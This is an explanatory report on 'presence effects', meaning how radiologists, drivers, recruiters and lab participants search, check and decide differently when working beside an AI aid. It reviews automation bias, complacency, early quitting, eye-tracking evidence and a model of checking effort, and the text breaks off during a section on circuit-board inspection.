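# How people change their behaviour when an AI system is present, and what this does to human-AI evaluation

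## What changes when people work beside an AI system

People who work with an artificial intelligence (AI) system often do their own part of the work differently from people who work without one. They may look in other places, try harder or less hard, or reach a different decision on the same evidence. This report uses *presence effect*, which is not an established term, for any change in human attention, effort or performance that occurs because an AI system is part of the work, or because people believe that it is. This includes responses to the AI's output and to the absence of output. Researchers have mostly studied such changes under other names, in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, and much of this research is older than present-day AI. The changes matter for safety because organisations often rely on a person to catch the AI's errors. They also matter for evaluation because an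 experiment that compares people with and without AI measures how the AI changed people's behaviour as well as what it contributed itself.

### A radiologist and a set of marks

An AI system can influence a person's decisions through its output, through the absence of output, and through the person's knowledge that it is present. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist looks at X-ray images of the breast, called mammograms, and decides whether to recall each woman for further tests or clear her. Suppose that software has already marked every spot that might be a tumour. The marks draw the radiologist's attention to those spots and suggest that something is wrong there. If an image has no marks, the radiologist may take this as a sign that the woman is healthy, even though the software has given no advice. Even before any image appears, knowing that the software is there might make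 the radiologist relax, take more care, or want to show that she can do without it. An experiment can vary one of these influences while holding the others constant.

Two measures recur in nearly every such experiment. *Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that the reader finds, which here means cancers recalled. *Specificity* is the share of target-free cases that the reader correctly clears. Take 10,000 imaginary women, 80 of whom have cancer:

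| | Recalled | Cleared | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 women with cancer | 64 (hits) | 16 (misses) | Sensitivity: 64 of 80, or 80% |
| 9,920 women without cancer | 149 (false alarms) | 9,771 (correctly cleared) | Specificity: 9,771 of 9,920, or 98.5% |

The rates in this invented example are realistic. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a difference of about five of the example's 80 cancers. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The AI marked suspicious findings, and its risk scores determined whether one radiologist or two would read an examination, according to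 Lund University. The trial therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from changes in the radiologists, but it does show that adding AI need not make screening worse.

### What readers made of a missing mark

An older British experiment began with a *reader study*, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of images with and without an aid. Fifty film readers judged 180 cases twice, once with printouts marked by a computer-aided detection program, a forerunner of today's AI aids, and once without. At least a week passed between the two readings of each set. This pause, called a *washout*, is meant to let memory and habit from one condition fade before the next. On average, the marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity.

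In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied what readers do when the program misses a cancer. The original trial had too few such cases, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases, half of them cancers. They chose the cancers so that the program had missed 20 of the 30, with no marks on nine and marks only in the wrong place on eleven. Twenty readers from the original trial judged the set with the program's printouts. They recalled 52% of the cancers, so few that the researchers suspected the cases themselves were the reason and recruited 19 other readers to judge the same images without the program. This second group recalled 68%, which is the *unaided baseline*, the human performance without AI against which aided performance is compared.

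| Share of correct decisions | With the program | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| Cancers with marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancers without any mark | 21% | 46% |
| Normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Normal cases without any mark | 94% | 88% |

The widest gap is on the unmarked cancers. It probably overstates the effect somewhat. The researchers thought of the second group only after seeing the first group's results, so they could not assign readers at random, and six of the cancers were probably invisible on film to anyone. Leaving those six out, the figures for unmarked cancers become 33% and 54%, which is still a large difference. The bottom row matters too: where a blank printout was right, readers who had it did better, and that difference was also statistically significant. (The differences for correctly marked cancers and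 for marked normal cases could be chance.)

Alberdi and colleagues think readers took the absence of marks as reassurance, and suggest two ways this could have led to missed tumours. Readers may have searched an unmarked image less thoroughly and never seen the tumour, or they may have seen something ambiguous and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. Recall decisions alone cannot distinguish between the two, but eye-movement records can help.

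Either way, the readers showed *automation bias*, which means following a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. It is less clear whether they also showed *complacency*, which means checking a machine or its task less often than its real error rate warrants. In the original trial, the program had missed between 27% and 35% of the cancers in each set. In the new set it missed about two thirds, and the researchers deliberately kept this from the readers. Any trust the readers had learned from the old error rate was out of date, but it is hard to call it careless. The readers also did not reliably notice the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its marks more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones. A *blind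 spot*, a kind of case on which an AI system regularly fails, can be hard for users to notice because the system often gives no sign of it.

Wrong output requires a different test from missing output. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms beside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The product was actually a *sham AI*, a pretend system for which the experimenters write the output, if any. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were *seeded errors*, wrong outputs that researchers include on purpose to see whether people catch them. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly,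 respectively.

To isolate the effect of knowing that an AI is involved, an experimenter has to keep the output the same and change only what people know about it. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment of this kind, in which four radiologists acted as second readers and reviewed first opinions from either an AI or a human colleague. For each case, the experiment randomised whether the second reader was told the source.

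### Where the idea comes from

Most of this has roots in human factors, the study of how people work with machines and equipment. The founding text is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers want to get rid of an unreliable operator, so they automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks that the designers could not think how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

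People are badly placed to monitor an automated system and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use and an operator who has not been running the process does not know its current state. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than ordinary running does. It is also close to contradictory to ask operators to judge whether a computer's decisions are good when the company installed it because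 it makes better decisions than they do.

Engineers of Bainbridge's time often listed what people do best and what machines do best, and divided the work accordingly. She joined other critics in calling this insufficient, and the criticism still holds. It leaves out how automating some tasks affects the work left to people. Easy work keeps a person practised and informed, so removing it can make the hard work harder. Bainbridge also warned against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because she thought they would stop trusting the system. Seeded errors could cause the same loss of trust.

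Unlike Bainbridge's operator, the radiologist still reads images herself, so she keeps some practice. But in both cases, the remedy makes the original problem worse. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) apply the same sense of irony to their own field and its reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

Later human-factors research measured the behaviour that Bainbridge had described. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed this research and tried to join its two main strands, complacency and automation bias. It found complacency in both experts and beginners when several tasks compete for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it. It found that automation bias also affected both experts and beginners, in teams as well as individually, and that neither training nor instructions prevented it. The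 review treats the two as overlapping results of how people allocate attention.

Researchers define "automation bias" and "complacency" differently. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice, and compare what happens when each failure first occurs after a run of correct performance. Alberdi and colleagues use "automation bias" for both. The broader usage is more convenient because it leaves "complacency" free to describe how people check, whatever error follows.

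### Three older relatives

*Reactivity* is a change in behaviour caused by knowing that one is being observed or studied. Its best-known form, the Hawthorne effect, is named after a Western Electric factory near Chicago where researchers altered the lighting, rest breaks and working hours between 1924 and 1932. The evidence for the effect is much weaker than the usual account suggests, in which output rose after almost any change because the workers responded to the attention. When the economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered and reanalysed the original lighting data, they found only slight signs of an effect. In both reactivity and presence effects, people work differently because of what they know about their situation, but reactivity depends on observation or a study, while a presence effect can continue through years of ordinary use.

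The John Henry effect occurs when people in a control group learn that others have an advantage and try harder to make up for it. It is named after a steel driver in American legend who learned that his output was being measured against a steam drill and worked himself to death to beat it. As with presence effects, people change their effort in response to a machine or some other advantage, but here the people who change are the ones who did not get it. The effect can therefore distort the unaided baseline without changing the aided group.

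Risk compensation is the theory that people take less care when they feel better protected. Some studies found that drivers with anti-lock brakes drove faster and braked later. The size of the effect is disputed, but it usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, and several studies of seat belts found no effect. A radiologist who searches an image less thoroughly because the AI's printout is blank is doing something similar. However, the AI's output is evidence about the image, whereas brakes provide no information about the road ahead, so a somewhat less thorough search may be justified.

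### Why separate tests do not predict the pair

Testing the AI and the radiologist separately is not enough to calculate their *joint performance*, meaning how well the two do together. Suppose the AI misses 10% of cancers and the radiologist, unaided, misses 32%, as Alberdi's second group did. If the misses were independent and she accepted all the AI's correct marks, the pair would miss only the cancers that both miss, which is 0.10 × 0.32, or about 3%.

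Both assumptions fail. The correct calculation is

*joint sensitivity = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀*

where *a* is the share of cancers that the AI marks correctly, *r₁* is the share of those that the radiologist recalls when she works with the AI, and *r₀* is the share that she recalls among the cancers the AI missed. A test of the AI alone yields *a*. No test of the radiologist alone yields *r₁* or *r₀*, because both describe what she does with the AI there.

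Alberdi's figures show how wrong the simple sum can be. Unaided readers missed 32% of all the cancers but 54% of those the program left unmarked, since images that are hard for software tend to be hard for people. Readers with the program missed 79% of the unmarked cancers. The rise from 54% to 79% is a presence effect, to the extent that the two groups were comparable, but the gap between 32% and 54% is not. Readers with the program also failed to recall 19% of the correctly marked cancers. For an AI that marks 90% of cancers correctly and leaves the rest blank, those rates give a joint sensitivity of 0.90 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.21, or 75%. The pair would miss 25% of the cancers instead of the 3% given by the simple sum. The rates come from an unusually hard test set, so this calculation is an illustration, not a forecast for any clinic. Separate tests of the person and the machine could not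 have produced this result, which is why methods such as Joint Activity Testing study the two working together.

An overall average can hide a presence effect. If the system leaves only one cancer in ten unmarked, a drop of 25 percentage points in sensitivity on those cancers lowers overall sensitivity by just 2.5 points, which a modest gain on the other cancers can offset. Something like this may have happened in the original British trial. According to AuntMinnieEurope, a radiology news site, a later analysis of the trial's data found positive and negative effects that varied with the reader's skill and the difficulty of the case, and that averaged out to no net change.

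The positive effects deserve as much attention as the negative ones. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents, doctors still in specialist training, revised their reading of a mammogram after seeing AI output. When they changed their rating of how suspicious the image was, their reasons were split fairly evenly between noticing a finding they had overlooked, trusting the AI more than themselves, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. The AI output therefore led to a useful second look in some cases and passive reassurance in others. Workload can also affect whether automation helps. Bainbridge cites experiments in which people controlled a single process better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator.

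People can also become more critical of a machine than of a colleague. In the double-reading study, second readers' odds of overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower when the AI read first. At the setting the researchers chose, the AI's specificity was 79.5%, against 84.5% for the human first readers, so it probably passed on more false alarms than the second readers' extra scrutiny could remove.

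## Where people look when an AI marks the scene

Eye tracking can help show whether readers like those in Alberdi's study overlook unmarked tumours or see and dismiss them. An eye tracker follows a person's gaze with a camera and identifies *fixations*, the short pauses in which the eye rests on one spot and takes in detail.

Eye-tracking researchers classify missed cancers by whether the reader looked at them and for how long. In a search error, the reader never looks directly at the cancer. In a recognition error, she looks at it too briefly to recognise it. In a decision error, she looks at it for some time but still clears the patient. Mammography readers look at about 70% of the lesions they miss, so search errors are the minority. An AI's marks could therefore make readers much more or less accurate without changing where they look.

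### How a search runs and when it stops

A search usually starts at whatever stands out. Conspicuous things draw the eye even when searchers know they are irrelevant, and software marks are designed to be conspicuous. Searchers stay on a suspicious spot until they have made up their minds about it, and they tend to stay longer on a marked spot because the mark gives them a reason for suspicion. A mark affects the rest of the image most at the point when the searcher stops looking.

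People keep poor track of what they have checked, so a searcher can't reliably stop at the point when she has checked everything. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes an experiment in which people looked at a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where their eyes had rested. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else had looked. The searcher instead relies on a rough sense of whether further looking is worthwhile. Psychologists call the point at which she gives up a quitting threshold.

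The threshold depends on how often targets appear. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when they appeared half the time, 16% when they appeared a tenth of the time, and 30% when they appeared one time in a hundred. Wolfe and Van Wert later proposed that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner and want more evidence before they report one.

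A trusted mark should also cause both changes. If software marks most targets, targets are rare in the unmarked regions, so a sensible searcher will spend less time there and be less willing to report a doubtful item as a target. *Early quitting* means ending a search sooner than one would without the mark.

Expectation may not be the only cause. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew, 2024) describes earlier work by Moher in which people stopped searching sooner and missed more targets when a conspicuous object was present, even though that object was never the target. An AI's mark might have the same effect simply because it stands out, whatever the searcher has learned about its accuracy.

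### Red circles among letters

Laboratory studies of this use simple displays so that experimenters can control what a mark covers and how often it is right. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and why might a Computer Aided Detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, tested 47 people without medical training in two experiments. The participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and red circles represented the marks a computer-aided detection system would make. A circle sometimes fell on the T and sometimes on an L.

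*CAD may lead to incomplete searching of images* (Ridley, 2012) describes a task in which people searched for Ts among Ls, with circles marking possible Ts. People looked at less of the display when there were circles, and they missed more Ts when a circle had fallen on an L. The paper concludes that the loss on unmarked targets roughly balanced the gain on marked ones. However, response times did not show the usual sign of early quitting, and some displays had several marks, which makes the result harder to interpret.

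Moher and colleagues designed a cleaner test. Each display showed twelve faint letters on a noisy background that imitates breast tissue, and a third of the displays had a T among the Ls. They analysed data from 163 people, mostly recruited online. One group never saw a circle. The other two saw a circle on every display with a T and on half of those without one. When there was a T, the circle surrounded it 75% of the time in one of these groups and 25% of the time in the other. The instructions were identical, so participants had to learn from experience how far to trust the circle.

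| | No circles | Circle right 75% of the time | Circle right 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ts found | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Ts found when the circle was on the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Ts found when the circle was on an L | – | 42% | 62% |
| Time to answer correctly that there was no T, with a circle on screen | 4.4 s (no circle) | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |

Good circles helped overall but did harm when they failed. Poor circles did no measurable harm, even though people in that group also checked the circled letter first. If people quit early only because the circles were conspicuous, both groups should have done so.

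The early quitters were partly right to quit, because finding an L inside a reliable circle gave them less reason to keep searching than finding one inside an unreliable circle. For every 100 trials with a T and 100 with a circle but no T, the more reliable circle fell on an L in 125, and a T was present in 25 of those (20%). The less reliable circle fell on an L in 175, and a T was present in 75 of those (43%). Participants showed some grasp of this difference when Moher and colleagues asked them afterwards, though they underrated the good circles and overrated the poor ones. Still, searching properly would have taken the early quitters only about a second longer, and by stopping they missed a third of the targets they would otherwise have found.

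The group with good circles was also faster on displays without a circle, taking 3.5 seconds compared with 4.4 in the other groups. Working with a reliable aid seems to have made people quicker in general, and a circle on the screen seems to have made them quicker still. This is less certain because a display without a circle never contained a T, so a participant who noticed the pattern could have answered at once. Few seem to have noticed, since the group with good circles put the chance of a T on such a display at 18% on average.

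### Marks from the start or after a first look

If a mark changes the search from the start, a simple remedy is to hide it until the person has looked. Kunar tested this on a task closer to the clinical one, training people with no background in radiology to look for tumours that she had pasted into real, healthy mammograms. In the first of two experiments, 20 participants saw 1,000 images in each condition, of which 100 contained a tumour. The software's box was on the tumour in 60 of these, somewhere else in 20, and absent in 20. In earlier experiments with a similar procedure, Kunar and colleagues had found that correct boxes improved detection, while misses rose sharply when the box was in the wrong place or absent.

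People missed fewer tumours overall, and raised no more false alarms, when the boxes always appeared after a first unaided look than when they were there from the start. When participants could choose whether to see the boxes, they asked for them on only 34% of trials, so a hospital that makes such an aid optional may lose much of its benefit.

People search an image differently when they know the software will mark it, even before the marks appear. Kunar describes eye-movement work by Du-Crow and colleagues, who compare the software to a safety net. People covered less of the image on a first look before the marks appeared than they did when there would be no marks at all. This fits with Kunar's result, since delaying the marks can be better than showing them at once and still leave a first look that is worse than an unaided one. It is also a fairly pure presence effect, because people had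 not yet seen any output from the software.

Warnings have a limited effect. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that a mild warning about the marks changed little. Explicitly telling people not to use the marks reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong, but when the researchers made cancers rarer, it reduced only false alarms. Participants still did worse with wrong marks in every experiment.

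### Three radiologists and a chest X-ray

*Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, January 2026) is a pilot study of three radiologists with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience. Each read 180 chest X-rays with boxes that supposedly came from an AI, then read them again without boxes at least two weeks later. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves to give a sensitivity and specificity of 80% each, and they told the radiologists those figures. Of the 120 X-rays with a nodule or mass in the lung, 96 had a correct box, 12 had no box, and 12 had a box only in the wrong place.

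On the 96 correctly marked X-rays, the readers reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner with the boxes and then looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds longer on the whole image and covered about 10 percentage points more of the lungs, which is the opposite of quitting early. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a similar result from a British study of CT colonography, a scan of the bowel, where the marks drew readers to polyps faster and also made them spend longer on the scans.

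Matsumoto and colleagues analysed gaze only where the AI's box was correct, but ending a search early should cause errors where the box is wrong or missing. Their accuracy figures for the 12 nodules on images with no box, broken down by reader, are more informative than the gaze data.

| With boxes / without boxes | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median reading time, correctly marked cases | 14.6 s / 10.2 s | 5.2 s / 4.4 s | 13.2 s / 8.6 s |
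| Median share of lungs covered, correctly marked cases | 86% / 68% | 53% / 47% | 74% / 62% |
| Unmarked nodules found, of 12 | 8 / 7 | 2 / 8 | 7 / 5 |
| Healthy X-rays without a box correctly cleared, of 48 | 35 / 45 | 47 / 31 | 42 / 46 |

The three radiologists responded too differently to the boxes for an average to describe any of them. The whole loss on unmarked nodules came from Radiologist 2, who was the fastest, covered the least of the lungs, and agreed with the boxes on 95% of all cases. A reader who mostly follows the boxes will treat an image without one as healthy, which is why Radiologist 2 also did so well on healthy X-rays without a box. The other two searched more widely with the boxes and found a few more of the unmarked nodules, but they also raised more false alarms on healthy images without a box.

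With twelve nodules and three readers, chance could have produced much of the result. All three also read with the boxes first, so their shorter and narrower searches in the second session may partly reflect familiarity with the images or impatience to finish.

### Ten NHS readers and the cancers the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, looked directly at cases on which a real system fails. Ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 mammography examinations while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They read without AI first. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial system made by Lunit, which displayed a prompt on any region that it scored at 10 or more on a suspicion scale of 0 to 100. The researchers filled the set with the system's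 errors on purpose:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 26 | 14 |
| No cancer | 6 | 14 |

On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of the 14 without AI and five or six with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which reports on the full paper in *Radiology* (July 2026), gives a p-value of 0.002 for the difference, so chance variation between the readings is an unlikely explanation.

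On the missed cancers, readers made fewer fixations with AI, as expected, but the rate fell only about 6%, from 0.47 per second to 0.44. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort that left lesions undetected. That could be part of the explanation, and an average over a whole image may hide a large change at the lesion. But a 6% drop is small beside a loss of nearly half the detections. Mammography readers generally look at most of the lesions they miss, so they probably looked at many of these cancers too, and dismissed doubtful findings that the AI had not marked.

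When the AI wrongly marked healthy cases, readers recalled fewer of these women with the AI than without it, and median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Had they simply followed the prompts, they would have recalled more. AuntMinnie describes one healthy mammogram with three prompts, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area on it when they read alone, and two did so with the AI. Perhaps they took such low scores as reassurance, in which case a visible mark can have much the same effect as no mark.

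Alternatively, the readers may have been generally less willing to recall anyone in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, as happened here. Because the unaided round always came first, the study cannot fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of reading the images again. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that fixations changed only where the AI was wrong, which makes a general change in looking less likely. But readers could become less willing to recall patients without their fixations changing, so that explanation remains possible.

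Hall also lists the limitations that Taib and colleagues acknowledge: few healthy cases that the AI had correctly not flagged, a single vendor's software, and readers who knew mammography well but had little experience with AI. With more practice, the readers might have learned where the system fails, or come to trust it more. In an accompanying editorial, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna leans towards greater trust, warning that radiologists used to a system that performs well might overlook a change after a software update.

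### Is less looking a loss?

A searcher with good information about where to look should look less elsewhere. The best evidence for this view is *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025). Twelve breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read 150 mammography examinations, half of them with cancer, with and without an AI system. With the AI, reading time hardly changed, but the radiologists' fixations covered 9.5% of the breast area instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4.

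Their accuracy improved, with the area under the curve (AUC) rising from 0.93 to 0.97. AUC is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy case. Sensitivity and specificity also rose, but neither rise was statistically significant. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and on average it was.

But an average like this can hide a loss on the cancers that the system misses. Moher's participants with reliable circles also did better overall, by 15 percentage points, but did 21 points worse where the circle was wrong. Both results came from the same search strategy. Gommers and colleagues have shown that looking less at the rest of the breast can help on average, and Taib and colleagues have weaker evidence that it may harm patients whose cancers the system misses.

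A narrower search does not always improve performance. Troya and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of people watching colonoscopy videos, which show the inside of the bowel, with and without software that marks polyps. With the software, their eyes travelled a shorter distance, but they reacted to polyps no faster and more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp. The software itself detected polyps faster than they did.

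Small test sets with many AI errors are a separate problem. The researchers chose the cases in the NHS set so that the AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers, so the 39% can't be used to estimate how many cancers would be missed in an ordinary clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a signal, its label for findings that rest on a single study or a design open to confounding. That seems fair, because 14 cancers is a small sample, and another 14 might have been easier or harder to see without a prompt.

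But including more cancers that the AI missed does not necessarily exaggerate the fall from 71% to 39%, because both figures are rates among those cancers. It would widen the gap only if it changed how the readers behave. In the laboratory, Moher's participants searched more thoroughly when the circles were often wrong. If radiologists respond similarly, a test with many AI errors should make them more careful than they would be with a system that almost never fails, which would tend to narrow the gap.

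The share of cancers in the set probably has a similar effect. Two thirds of the NHS cases had cancer. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that when only 1% of cases had cancer, readers missed cancers that they found when half the cases did. Commenting on the study by Gommers and colleagues, Jeremy Wolfe, who researches visual search at Harvard, puts the prevalence in North American screening at about 0.4% (Diagnostic Imaging, 2025). He notes that even if software removed half the women as healthy, the prevalence among the rest would only double to 0.8%. According to Kunar, experiments by Drew and colleagues found that wrong marks harmed performance more when targets were rare.

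None of this shows how large the effect is in practice. Readers miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare, with or without AI, and rarity could widen or narrow the gap between the two. The objection does establish that the loss affects few women at a time. A reader in ordinary screening could work for months without seeing many cancers that the software has missed, so she also has little chance to notice the problem.

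### Watching a machine over time

Unlike an X-ray, the scene that pilots and drivers watch keeps changing, so it matters how often they look back at the part the machine is handling. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit. An automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected some faults but missed others. Its reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

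After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse at catching the faults it missed. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught faults very well and the pattern of reliability made no difference. The volunteers could evidently monitor the system, but they stopped when other work competed for their attention and they had no new reason to check it. This resembles what happened with Moher's reliable circles. It is a problem for designers, since no one wants an erratic system just to keep people watching.

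Partial automation in cars creates similar conditions on public roads. The car steers and keeps its speed and distance, while the driver is still responsible for watching the road. Morando and colleagues (2021) studied where Tesla owners looked in everyday driving shortly before and after they switched off Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. Drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, and did not make up for this with longer looks ahead. The comparison probably overstates the system's effect, because people often take over when something on the road demands their attention.

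Changes within the same drivers are harder to attribute to other causes. Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent cars to 20 volunteers for four weeks. By the end, drivers using a system that both steered and controlled speed were more than twice as likely to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone as they had been at the start. Growing comfort with a borrowed car may account for some of the increase.

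Car makers use warnings to counter inattention, and drivers learn how to respond to them. In a study published in 2024 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, people new to Autopilot typically responded to its attention warnings within a few seconds, often by nudging the steering wheel. A nudge satisfies the system even if the driver hasn't looked up. Records of where drivers look are better evidence of attention than hands on the wheel, but a driver can look at the road and still not register what is there, as happened with the mammograms.

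## How much effort people make when an AI shares or checks their work

People who check an AI's work choose how much effort to make, often without noticing. Checking takes time and concentration and helps only when there is an error to find, so people who trust an AI have a reason to check it less. This can be sensible for them, but the finished work may then contain more errors than if they had used a worse AI and checked it more carefully.

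### A model of the checker's choice

Suppose an AI gets each case wrong with probability *q*, and a person checks its output. She chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which is her chance of catching an error if there is one. An uncaught error costs her *L*. Effort costs her *k·e²/2*, so each extra bit of care costs more than the last. Her expected cost per case is

*q(1 − e)L + k·e²/2*

Adding a little effort reduces the expected loss from errors at the rate *qL* and raises the cost of effort at the rate *ke*. Her total cost is lowest where the two rates are equal, which gives

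*e = qL/k*, up to a maximum of 1.

The table gives the results for *L/k* = 5, an invented value at which the loss from an uncaught error is ten times the effort of completely checking one case.

| AI error rate (*q*) | Effort (*e*) | Cases with an uncaught error | Checker's total cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0% | 0.50*k* |
| 10% | 0.5 | 5% | 0.38*k* |
| 5% | 0.25 | 3.75% | 0.22*k* |
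| 1% | 0.05 | 0.95% | 0.05*k* |

When the AI's error rate falls from 20% to 10%, the error rate of the finished work rises from zero to 5%. The checker is still better off, because she saves more in effort than she loses through errors. The finished work has the most errors when *q = k/2L*, which is 10% here. Lowering the AI's error rate further does reduce the remaining errors, but the finished work is error-free again only if the AI makes no errors at all.

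The pattern in this illustration depends on the stakes. If she lost twice as much from an uncaught error, she would check fully at an error rate of 10% too. But *L* is only the checker's own loss. A patient or customer may lose far more from an uncaught error, and then the level of effort that suits the checker is too low for them.

Her effort also depends on how often she thinks the AI is wrong. If she thinks it is wrong 5% of the time when the true figure is 10%, she will make an effort of 0.25 and leave errors in 7.5% of cases. At her stakes, the true error rate warrants an effort of only 0.5, which would still leave errors in 5% of cases, so only the extra 2.5 percentage points come from complacency in this report's sense.

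The model leaves out at least two things that matter in practice. A check can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a person can spend the usual time on a check while thinking less about it.

### Recruiters with a better and a worse AI

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out a related model and tests it on professional recruiters. In the model, a recruiter sees an AI's signal about a candidate and either accepts it or spends a fixed amount of effort to find out the truth. She investigates only if the signal leaves her unsure enough. She always investigates with a useless AI and never needs to with a perfect one, but with an AI in between she sometimes accepts a wrong signal. Her accuracy therefore falls and then rises as the AI improves.

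That result depends on the assumption that investigating always reveals the truth. So does his finding that people who underrate an AI make more accurate decisions with it, because in the model their distrust makes them investigate.

Dell’Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelance platform at their usual hourly rates. Each judged 44 applications for a software job, deciding whether the applicant's mathematical ability was above a certain threshold. He had built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that includes a mathematics test, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% of the time, one right about 85% of the time, or perfect predictions, and told them how accurate their AI was. They practised on 12 applications with feedback, the last eight of them with their AI. The other 32 counted towards a bonus of up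 to $20. Recruiters had to click to open each part of an application, so Dell’Acqua could measure effort by clicks as well as time.

Recruiters with an AI were more accurate on average than those without one, whichever AI they had. Those with the 75% AI did better than those with the 85% AI in every version of the main analysis, but the difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point score that accounted for the recruiters' confidence. The difference in whether they made the right decision could be due to chance.

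The evidence on effort fits the theory better. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI followed its recommendations less often than those with the 85% accurate AI, and they spent more time on each application and clicked more. They also worked harder than recruiters with no AI, which neither model explains. Perhaps knowing that a quarter of the recommendations were wrong led them to look for mistakes, and they found this more absorbing than reading applications without recommendations.

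More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the 75% AI but worse with the 85% AI and with perfect predictions. Nobody can improve on a perfect prediction, so the more experienced recruiters must have overruled correct advice more often. The simple model leaves out this possibility. An experienced person's extra independent judgement helps with a poor AI but does harm with a very good one.

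Dell'Acqua also reports that recruiters with the 75% AI learned to work with it and improved. His comparison of the earlier and later halves of the scored applications doesn't support this, since accuracy barely changed in any group. If these recruiters did learn, it was probably during the practice round.

Popular accounts have overstated Dell'Acqua's result. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* as saying that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Dell'Acqua's own results contradict the comparison with no AI. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a summary from the AI Institute at Harvard Business School, correctly adds that Dell'Acqua does not advise organisations to use worse AI. It suggests designing the tool to keep people attentive, for example by having them engage with a case before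 they see the recommendation.

The stakes were also low. A $20 bonus for 32 applications is about 60 cents per application. A recruiter who might lose a client over a bad hire has more reason to check. Dell'Acqua suggests that stronger incentives might reduce the problem.

### Circuit boards after a robot

Time and clicks measure only the visible part of effort. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which these measures hardly changed but people still missed more defects. The experiment studied *social loafing*, the tendency to try less hard in a team than alone. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, people who double-checked chemical products after a nearly faultless colleague checked less often as time went on, and missed more defects than people who worked alone. The 2023 experiment replaced the colleague with a robot.

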